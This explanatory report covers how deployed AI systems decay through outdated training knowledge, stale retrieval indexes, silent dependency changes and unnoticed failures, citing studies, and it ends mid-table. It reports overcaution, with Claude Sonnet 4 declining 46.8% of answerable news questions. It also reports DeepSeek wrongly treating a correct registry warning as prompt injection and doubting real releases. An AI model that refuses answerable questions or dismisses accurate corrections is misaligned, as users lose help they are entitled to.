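# How deployed AI systems decay: outdated knowledge, changing dependencies and the maintenance that could catch them

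## What decays in an AI system whose model stays the same?

A deployed AI system is a working application built around a trained model, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a program that answers questions from hospital staff. Most such applications now use a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used to compute its replies, and these do not degrade with time. The application can still give worse and less safe answers in its second year than in its first, because the quality of its answers also depends on documents, instructions, other programs and the outside world. Decay is this loss of correctness or safety in a system that worked acceptably when it was deployed.

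### The parts of a deployed system

The operator is the organisation that runs the application and is responsible for it, such as the hospital or the bank. The provider is the company that supplies the model, usually over the internet through an API, which is a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another and receives responses.

Besides the weights, a typical application has a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes to the model with every question. It may also have an index, a searchable copy of a collection of documents. In a step called retrieval, the application finds passages in the index that are relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a calculator or a patient database. Guardrails are filters, rules, instructions or permissions meant to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions.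 Serving software runs the model and carries text between these parts.

Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that moves data into and out of the machine-learning code.

Different parties control different parts of a deployed AI system. The operator writes the system prompt, chooses the documents and usually sets its own filters. The provider holds the weights and the software that serves them, and it may add safety filters that the operator never sees. Other companies own many of the tools. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task, and CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), an industry document, also gives platform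 providers and application developers separate roles. This division leaves the operator responsible for parts it cannot inspect. Providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the API address, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy*. An operator that notices different behaviour cannot tell which of these changed, or whether the model's output simply varied at random.

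Most makers of AI products are in this position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An operator that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers controls the weights, but its documents and tools can still go out of date.

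### A hospital medicines assistant

In an imaginary hospital, doctors and nurses ask an AI assistant about medicines. The hospital rents the model from a provider, keeps an index of prescribing guidelines and pays another company for a dose calculator. A doctor enters a patient's age, weight and kidney function and asks how much of a blood thinner to prescribe. The application retrieves the guideline for that drug and sends it to the model with the system prompt and the question. The model calls the calculator and uses the result to write an answer. An output filter then blocks the answer if the dose exceeds the maximum on the hospital's list.

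Any of these parts can be at fault while the weights stay exactly as they were:

| Part | Who can change it | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider | Training ended before regulators warned against combining two drugs, and the model describes the combination as safe |
| System prompt | Hospital | It directs questions about newborns to a telephone extension that the hospital has since closed |
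| Index of guidelines | Hospital | It holds last year's guideline for the blood thinner, with a higher dose than the current one |
| Dose calculator | Tool supplier | The supplier has renamed the field for kidney function; the calculator ignores the old name and returns the dose for healthy kidneys |
| Output filter | Hospital | Its list of maximum doses lacks a drug licensed last month, so any dose of that drug passes |
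| Serving software | Provider and hospital | An update has reduced how much text reaches the model, cutting off the end of long guidelines, where the warnings are |

### Fault, failure and latent fault

Reliability engineers separate a defect from the harm it does. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event that occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A latent fault is one that is present but shows no sign until someone needs the faulty part. (Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault "dormant" and keep "latent" for errors that nobody has detected.)

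The fault in the hospital assistant's system prompt begins on the day the telephone extension closes, but it doesn't cause a failure until the night a nurse with a newborn patient needs the number. Until then, every answer the assistant gives may be right, and the assistant would pass a test of common questions every time.

Avižienis and colleagues count omissions, cases where someone should have acted and did not, among the faults that people cause. A hospital that leaves last year's guideline in its index has committed such a fault. Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by the system's function rather than by the written description of that function. An index that holds exactly the documents on the hospital's approved list meets its specification. But if the list is out of date, the doctor still gets the wrong dose, and the fault lies in the specification.

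### Two routes to decay

A system can decay because the world changes but its contents don't. The contents become stale, meaning they were once correct but have since been superseded. Examples are the old blood-thinner guideline, the model's knowledge of drug combinations and the filter's list of maximum doses.

A system can also decay because a dependency changes while the application stays the same. A dependency is anything outside the application that it relies on, such as a model service, a software library, a tool or a data source. The renamed field in the dose calculator is one such change. It is also a silent change, in which every request still succeeds but the result means or does something different.

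The two routes can produce the same symptom. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of a stale index and an unannounced update by the provider, both of which reach the user as a wrong answer from the model. They need different repairs, however. Replacing a wrong guideline does not undo a provider's change to the model, which may require going back to an earlier version.

The older idea is that software decays because the world around it changes. Meir Lehman began to study this in the late 1960s on OS/360, IBM's operating system, and over the following decades formulated eight "laws of software evolution". *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) restates them. The laws concern what Lehman called E-type programs, which deal with a problem or activity in the real world. An S-type program, by contrast, only has to satisfy a formal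 specification. The law of Continuing Change (1974) is that an E-type program becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. The law of Declining Quality (1996) is that its quality will appear to fall unless people rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings.

Both laws hold because programmers build assumptions into their work, mostly without recording them, and later events make some of those assumptions false. Even a component with a mathematical proof of correctness takes on E-type characteristics once it is part of a working system. The dose limits in the hospital's dose calculator can go out of date even if its arithmetic stays correct.

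The laws are not equally well supported. Critics objected that Lehman had drawn them from a single, untypical system and had not defined his terms precisely. Later data from several industrial systems were broadly consistent with six of the eight laws, including Continuing Change, but Lehman and Ramil report that the data neither supported nor contradicted Declining Quality. The claim that systems need continual adaptation is therefore better supported than the claim that quality falls without it, and neither law gives a rate of decay.

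David Parnas took up an obvious objection to the whole idea: a program is a mathematical object, so if it is correct today it will be correct in a hundred years. In *Software Aging* (1994), Parnas granted that this was true and denied that it was relevant. The first software product Parnas built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right antique computer, yet nobody would use it. It had aged "even though nobody has touched it". Parnas named this cause "lack of movement" and set beside it "ignorant surgery", the damage done by people who modify a program without understanding its design. (A program that slows down because it fails to release memory has a different and more easily cured complaint.)

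An AI system's age can be harder to notice than that of Parnas's old program, whose users would have seen it at once and gone elsewhere. A stale medicines assistant gives its users no such hint, because an old dose looks exactly like a current one.

Both of Parnas's causes lie with the software's owners, who either fail to change it or change it badly. Sculley and colleagues added changes made by somebody else. They wrote about technical debt, a metaphor for the long-term problems caused by building quickly. One form of it is the "unstable data dependency", an input that another team may alter at any time. For example, a model may learn to fit a calibration error in one of its inputs. If the other team then corrects the error without notice, the model's behaviour immediately changes for the worse. Sculley and colleagues drew this lesson from practice and did not measure how often it happens,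 and they wrote about models that a company trains for itself. When a company rents its model, the provider can make such changes too.

Sculley and colleagues proposed freezing a copy of the input and using it until someone has checked the new version. Keeping a dependency at one named version is called pinning. They noted that the frozen copy may become stale. Pinning therefore protects a system from changes in its dependencies but leaves it more exposed to changes in the world, and an operator cannot avoid both by leaving everything alone. A rented model can be pinned only until the retirement date set by its provider, after which every request to the old version fails, as Kim (2026) explains in *When the Model Retires*.

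### Decay, attack and wrong aims

An attack differs from decay in its intent. Avižienis and colleagues divide human-made faults into malicious ones, introduced to do harm, and nonmalicious ones, which include mistakes, bad decisions and incompetence. Decay belongs with the nonmalicious faults. One incident can involve both decay and an attack, because an outside attack succeeds only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in. For example, an attacker might exploit a maintenance fault such as a filter that has fallen behind current evasion methods.

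Decay also differs from a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend, though the two are often grouped together. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, summarises an international expert report on general-purpose AI that places both reliability problems and possible loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from malicious use. Maintenance can help distinguish them. If the hospital updates its guidelines, prompt, calculator and filter and the bad answers stop, the cause was decay. A model with wrong aims would keep those aims even if the application were perfectly maintained, and may have had them since the first day of service.

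### Why no alarm goes off

Operators of online services already monitor them around the clock. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliability, recommends four measurements above all: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how full the system is. Suppose the supplier of the dose calculator renames its field for kidney function, and the assistant recommends too high a dose as a result. All four measurements would still look normal, because replies arrive in the usual time, the number of questions is unchanged, every request returns the standard success code, and the servers have spare capacity.

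Google counts a successful reply with the wrong content as an error, but a count of failed requests will not include it. According to the chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect it. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled content failure, because the system delivers wrong information without a warning.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a reply a "silent API failure" when it is well formed and carries the success code but contains a wrong number. Li and Guo (2026) observe in *SilentProbe* that commercial APIs can report success both when a query matched nothing and when the server could not interpret it. If the dose calculator did this, its reply for a patient who needs no adjustment would look the same as its reply when it did not recognise the kidney value.

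The application's own code can hide even an outright failure. Kim found that some programs whose rented model had been retired turned the resulting error message into an empty result or a polite apology. One of them, which identified dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A language model can make an error even harder to notice. In an agent system that Wu (2026) describes in *When Errors Become Narratives*, an error page got into the model's source material, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a crisis that had never happened. The system sent this to its user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

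People have to find the failures that automated monitors miss. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap arises because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. The figures also cover all kinds of incidents, including slow responses and failed deployments. Wu studied only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, 22 of them in one personal-assistant system, and reported that a person caught roughly 70% by reading the output. One small system cannot establish a general rate, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026)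 report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage. Reading the output also catches a failure only if the reader can recognise a wrong answer. The user of Wu's system had built it, but a doctor who asks a hospital's AI assistant for a dose often asks because they do not know it.

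## What goes wrong when a model's knowledge is out of date?

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, after which the training data contains little or nothing. Providers seldom add to a finished model's knowledge, because retraining is expensive and training on new text can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model therefore usually keeps the same cutoff for as long as operators use it, and its knowledge becomes more outdated over time. Researchers have documented the resulting problems in medical advice, in answers about the news and in the software that AI agents write.

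### Stated and effective cutoffs

Most providers publish a single cutoff date for each model, though *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as having none. A single date can mislead, because a model's knowledge of different subjects may end at different times. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff". For a source that changes over time, such as an encyclopedia or a legal code, this is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. In the paper's example, a person asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model learned the 2022 tax code.

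Cheng and colleagues found effective cutoffs using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is lower for text that resembles the training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff. Three models trained only on the Pile, a public collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's training data included Wikipedia as of March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019.

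RedPajama's training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. Much of the data came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and even a recent crawl picks up many old copies of articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Software meant to remove duplicates missed copies that differed slightly, for example in spacing, so old versions often appeared several times and the 2023 version usually once. The makers of the Pile deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Adding current text to the training data is therefore not enough if older versions outnumber it.

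Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which a customer who rents a model may not have. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used ordinary questions instead. They asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which scores dropped. Four of their results show how far the available dates can disagree:

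| Model | Cutoff stated by the provider | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024 and June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

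Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a later stage of training added only a limited amount of recent text. Refusals may also have lowered the score for the middle period, because the model declined 46.8% of those questions, and a refusal scores badly even if the model could have answered.

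### Why an expired fact looks current

A superseded guideline stays in the training data, where it still reads as clear and authoritative. If its replacement came out after the training cutoff, nothing in the data shows that the guidance changed. A model also has no clock, so it receives today's date only if the application supplies it.

Models are often unreliable about when facts were true, even within the period their training covers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small open models about 18 recurring facts, phrasing each question three ways, and found that the answers did not consistently indicate one current year. Some answers were real but older than the model's cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked models what earlier editions of medical guidelines had recommended.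 The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the latest editions, and their answers changed erratically from one year to the next.

Providers train many models to decline questions about events after the cutoff, with varying results. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last drop in scores, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. This training helps only when a question is visibly about something recent. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff, but nothing in the question hinted at the change. The model cited older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no uncertainty.

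### Superseded medical advice

Medicine suits this kind of research because official bodies publish dated revisions of their advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers the evidence on medical questions and updates its conclusions. It identifies 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, including 512 on which the verdict had changed. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little.

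Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, classified each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, without looking anything up. They gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases. Random guessing among the three verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so these figures are less alarming than they seem. Six of the eight models agreed better with the old verdicts than with the new ones, but the differences were small. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a definite verdict, so an outdated answer often meant missing a finding rather than recommending something harmful.

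Other results in the study are harder to explain by guessing. Vladika and colleagues found many references to years-old reviews in the models' explanations. Scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. In the public training data of one model, OLMo 2, the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones because they had had longer to spread across the web. Cheng and colleagues found the same imbalance with Wikipedia.

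To distinguish outdated knowledge from guessing, Guan and colleagues built 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between editions of clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the two wrong answers 2.9%. Random guessing would produce the two wrong answers twice as often as the outdated one, but GPT-5 chose them about a fifth as often, so most of its identifiable errors were advice that had once been correct. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose outdated advice 25.3% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff.

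Both studies measured answers to test questions, and neither shows that a patient was harmed. They also tested models that providers have since replaced. But a busy doctor could miss errors of this kind. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rationale for a drug against advanced urinary tract cancer. The rationale cited a 27% response rate and the resulting recommendation, but left out the later withdrawal and the negative results of the confirmatory research. A reader who checked the cited figure would find it accurate.

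### Denial of recent events

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". Perplexity answered that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that any claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

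*Wired* called these answers expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagreed. On 5 January, its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the automatic decision about whether to search was at fault. Searches cost money and slow down replies, and chatbots do not run one for every question. A spokesperson for Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR took to mean that the system had used less computing power on it.

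The comparison uses one question asked at two different times, and far more coverage was available by 5 January. It still shows that an application can avoid wrong answers caused by a model's cutoff if it searches. Without a search, the application relies on the old training data.

A larger test soon afterwards suggests that flat denial is not typical of chatbots that search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February with multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reporting. The best three answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of questions correctly, although accuracy fell by 16–17% in a separate check that required written answers. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no relevant page or used a page on the same topic that contained different facts.

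When the researchers also slipped a false detail into some questions, accuracy fell to 19.0% for GPT-5 and to 70.0% for Grok 4. This gives providers a reason to make chatbots challenge what users tell them. But when a model's knowledge is out of date, it can end up challenging a user who is right. If a nurse tells the hospital's medicines assistant that a regulator recalled a drug that morning, an assistant without access to current notices may reply that there has been no recall.

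### Old software versions written from memory

Programmers build software largely from packages that other people maintain. A project lists its packages, often with version numbers, in a file called a manifest, and a public registry records every release. Coding agents, which write and run programs, now choose many of these packages and versions. If an agent writes a version number from memory, the project can be out of date from the start.

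Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (a language or platform together with its packages). Each task specified a feature without mentioning packages or versions. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attempted every task three times. Sharma and colleagues counted a declaration as stale if it would not fetch the latest release, and excluded runs in which the agent never declared the package in question.

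| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The totals depend heavily on GitHub Actions. Without it, the rates would be about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Most of the other ecosystems have a command that adds the newest release of a package, and the agents generally used it. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component that had reached version 7.0.1.

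The results for Maven also suggest that looking things up matters more than having a recent cutoff. Opus checked the Maven registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14. But lookups did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index, and once found the latest release of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues then added a registry check called YUL. When an agent tries to save a manifest or install a specific version, YUL looks up each package in its registry. If a version is stale or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the action and returns a message, which includes the latest version if the package is stale. The agent then tries again. In a second set of runs with YUL in place, the agents first wrote a stale version about as often as before. Of those runs, 39 of 42 with Opus (93%)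 and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek (96%) ended on the latest release.

Two of the three failures with Opus involved a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL does not read, and the third was a deliberate choice for compatibility. The two DeepSeek failures resembled the chatbots' denials about Venezuela. YUL's message recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek's written reasoning treated it as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. In one run the reasoning was that "v7 doesn't exist". Similar doubts appeared in 11 of DeepSeek's runs, though it often then accepted the correction. No such doubts appeared with Opus, but the difference may come from how the coding tools present these messages rather than from the models. Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed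 them on as unexplained error messages.

A stale version may have no known security flaws, and YUL did not count flaws. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated packages are four times as likely to have security issues, but this is a correlation, and badly maintained systems may have other weaknesses too. Some old versions are also the right choice. Both agents kept an older release of a Go package because newer ones required a version of Go that the machine did not have, and in most runs of one task they chose an old release of Kotlin to suit a project that needed Java 7.

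Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared how often agents and people chose package versions with known vulnerabilities. They examined 117,062 package changes in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) across 2,807 popular GitHub projects, and counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw had been disclosed before the pull request. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 additions and updates (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix, because 36.8% of them required moving to a new major version, which may break existing code, compared with 12.9% of the people's.

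Agents also introduced more vulnerabilities than they removed (924 against 826), while people introduced 659 and removed 1,975. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Singla and colleagues did not know whether agents and people were doing similar work. The work seems to have differed, since the human pull requests changed almost ten packages each on average and the agents' fewer than two. People may have been carrying out large upgrades to remove old flaws. The study also does not show that agents took the vulnerable versions from memory. Its best-supported finding is that both groups regularly passed over a safer version that was already available.

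### Remedies

Retraining is the most thorough remedy, but only the provider can retrain a rented model, and the new model will still have a cutoff, just a later one. It may also still favour old information. The Pile shows that repeating a current source in the training data can help, but a provider would have to know which sources matter to its customers and find the outdated copies of each.

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer on a particular fact without full retraining. An editor specifies the fact, such as a drug's new maximum daily dose, and a program calculates a small change to the model's weights that should make the new value the most likely answer without affecting unrelated answers. The edit should also change the model's answer when someone asks how many tablets a patient may take in a day, but researchers have had to study separately whether edits carry over to such related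 questions.

This method fits medical revisions poorly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,709 guideline changes into 12 kinds. Many added a recommendation, changed which patients were eligible, or made the advice stronger or weaker, rather than replacing one fact with another. Vladika and colleagues name knowledge editing as a possible remedy for outdated medical answers but did not test it. A hospital that rents its model could not edit it without access to the weights.

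Stating today's date in the system prompt takes almost no effort. It can make clear to the model that time has passed since its cutoff, and may lead it to run a search if it can. But the date doesn't tell the model what has changed. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that even when models are given a document, they respond only modestly to a change of date alone.

Of these remedies, only looking facts up gives the model new information at the moment it answers. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization released its 2024 hepatitis B guideline, using five cases the researchers wrote on which the old and new guidelines differed. GPT-4's agreement with the new guideline was 51% without the guideline's text and 91% with it. Five cases are very few, and the researchers gave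 the model exactly the right document. When Guan and colleagues gave models search tools to find the evidence themselves, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.15% to a gain of 14.14%.

Even when a model has the right document, it may not fully apply the update. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but it applied the revision in full in only 77.9%. Another model graded these answers. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of answers from a much smaller model and found the same kind of gap between recognising a change and applying it.

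The registry check did better for reasons that do not all apply to medicine. YUL runs every time, whether or not the model decides to search, and it blocks the wrong answer instead of only offering the right one. An operator could build both features into a medicines assistant. But a package registry also lists one latest release for each package, which a program can compare with what the agent wrote, whereas medical guidance comes from many bodies, varies by country and depends on the patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when a supplied document conflicts with a model's training, the model can err by keeping to outdated knowledge or by deferring to a document that is wrong.

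## Does retrieval cure outdated knowledge?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets an operator correct outdated knowledge by replacing a document instead of retraining the model. It works very well when the documents are current. But documents go out of date too, and a model given an outdated one often repeats the outdated information, even when it would have answered correctly without the document.

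### From document to answer

Retrieval usually takes six steps. The search relies on an embedding model, a separate model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a question about blood thinners can find a passage about anticoagulants. In the hospital's medicines assistant, outdated information could get in at any step:

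| Step | What the application does | How outdated information gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies guidelines from the hospital's files | Nobody has replaced a withdrawn guideline, or the application copies the new one weeks late |
| Split | Cuts each guideline into short passages | A passage loses the cover page that gave its date |
| Embed | Computes an embedding for each passage | The hospital changes its embedding model and keeps the old embeddings |
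| Index | Stores the passages and embeddings for searching | Passages from deleted guidelines remain |
| Search | Finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's | Old and new versions of a guideline are about equally close |
| Answer | Sends the passages and the question to the model, and may keep the answer for reuse | The stored answer outlives the guideline behind it |

### Late refreshes and deleted documents

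Even after the hospital replaces a file, the index holds the old text until the next refresh. In Amazon's Bedrock service, the operator must start a sync each time it adds, changes or removes files, according to Amazon's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. Other systems refresh on a schedule. Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* gives a minimum interval of five minutes, which is frequent enough for medical guidelines as long as the schedule keeps running. A longer interval leaves a larger share of the documents in the index out of date.

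Deletions are easier to miss than additions. For some data sources, Microsoft tells operators of its search service to mark a document as deleted, update the index, and only then delete the document. If they delete the document first, an "orphan" copy stays in the index until someone removes it by hand. Microsoft's *Manage a data deletion detection policy* warns that items deleted from one of its databases may stay in the index unless the operator has set up a policy to track deletions.

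A user on Microsoft's support forum described a more confusing case in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*. Their system built two indexes in sequence, and deleted files disappeared from the first but remained in the final one. An operator who checked only the first index would have concluded that the deletion had worked. This is a single report.

### A new embedding model on an old index

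Operators replace embedding models because newer ones often search better, but embeddings from different models are not interchangeable. According to Google's developer guide *Embeddings*, the embeddings from the company's two current models are incompatible, and customers who switch must re-embed all their existing data. Both models produce lists of 3,072 numbers by default, so checking the length of the list would not reveal that embeddings from the two models had been mixed. The search would still return the closest matches, but many would be the wrong passages.

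In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) tested searches that used a new embedding model on an old index, with three collections of a million texts each. These searches found only 59% to 72% as many of the right texts as searches after full re-indexing. Vejendla then trained small adapters to convert the new model's embeddings into the old kind, and reported that they recovered 95% to 99% of the performance of full re-indexing.

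Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, objected that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old embedding model, which the operator could have kept. In one typical upgrade, the new model raised the share of relevant passages found from 83.4% to 88.1%. An adapter therefore had to retain 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old one, and the best of five kinds of adapter retained 64%. An adapter beat the old model in only one of 15 pairs of models, by a margin too small to count as an improvement.

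The two studies may disagree because they defined a right answer differently. Vejendla treated the texts that the new model ranked highest as the right answers, while Zhao and colleagues used separate judgments of relevance. Zhao and colleagues also point out that an operator who wants to retire the old index must eventually re-embed every document, so reusing the index only postpones the work.

### Old and new versions side by side

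An index often holds several versions of the same document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changed from 30 to 60 days. Both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well, so similarity cannot identify the current one.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often searches return outdated text and how that text affects answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used language models to turn factual changes into questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine covering 219,463 current and old documents.

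When the search engine did not favor newer documents, it put an outdated document in its top five results for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. When Ouyang and colleagues lowered the scores of older documents, the figure fell to 49.5% for outdated documents, but it also fell to 70.2% for current ones. Similarly, embedding models that found more of the current passages also found more of the outdated ones.

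Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether language models could resolve the conflict on their own. Each model received the current date, the date each passage was last modified and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table compares the models' answers when they received one current passage and two irrelevant ones with their answers when an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones. In the remaining answers, the models expressed uncertainty.

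| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The order of the passages also mattered, and the better order differed between models. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42.1% correctly with the current passage first and 70.0% with it last. An operator that tunes the order for one model could therefore lose accuracy by keeping that order after switching to another.

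Retrieving only outdated passages was riskier than finding nothing useful. The models often gave a confident wrong answer when they had an outdated passage, but tended to admit that they did not know when they found nothing useful.

HoH may be harder than an ordinary web search in one respect, because its outdated texts are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles and closely resemble the current ones. Outdated information on the web comes from many sources and varies more.

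### Correct answers overturned by old documents

A wrong answer in HoH could come from the outdated passage or from gaps in the model's own knowledge. *Stale-Document Poisoning* separates the two. It collects 317 "knowledge reversals", in which official sources show that once-correct information no longer holds: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

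The researchers asked each model the questions without any documents and set aside those it got wrong. They then asked the rest again with one outdated document. The poisoning rate is the share of these initially correct answers that were no longer correct with the document. The documents reported advice that had once been valid, and nobody had tampered with them, despite the term "poisoning".

The models did need retrieval for recent medical reversals. Without documents, twelve models answered 88% to 100% of questions correctly on 33 reversals that were years old, but did worse on the 87 recent ones. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 76%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 100% to 87% and Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to 64%. The gap was statistically significant for ten of the twelve, although the recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

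Supplying current documents almost completely closed this gap. With them, six open models each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 recent medical questions.

Outdated documents could be almost as persuasive, depending on the wording around them. The researchers varied whether the document carried the label "most current" and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the shares of previously correct medical answers that an outdated document overturned:

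| Label on the document | Instruction to follow it | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
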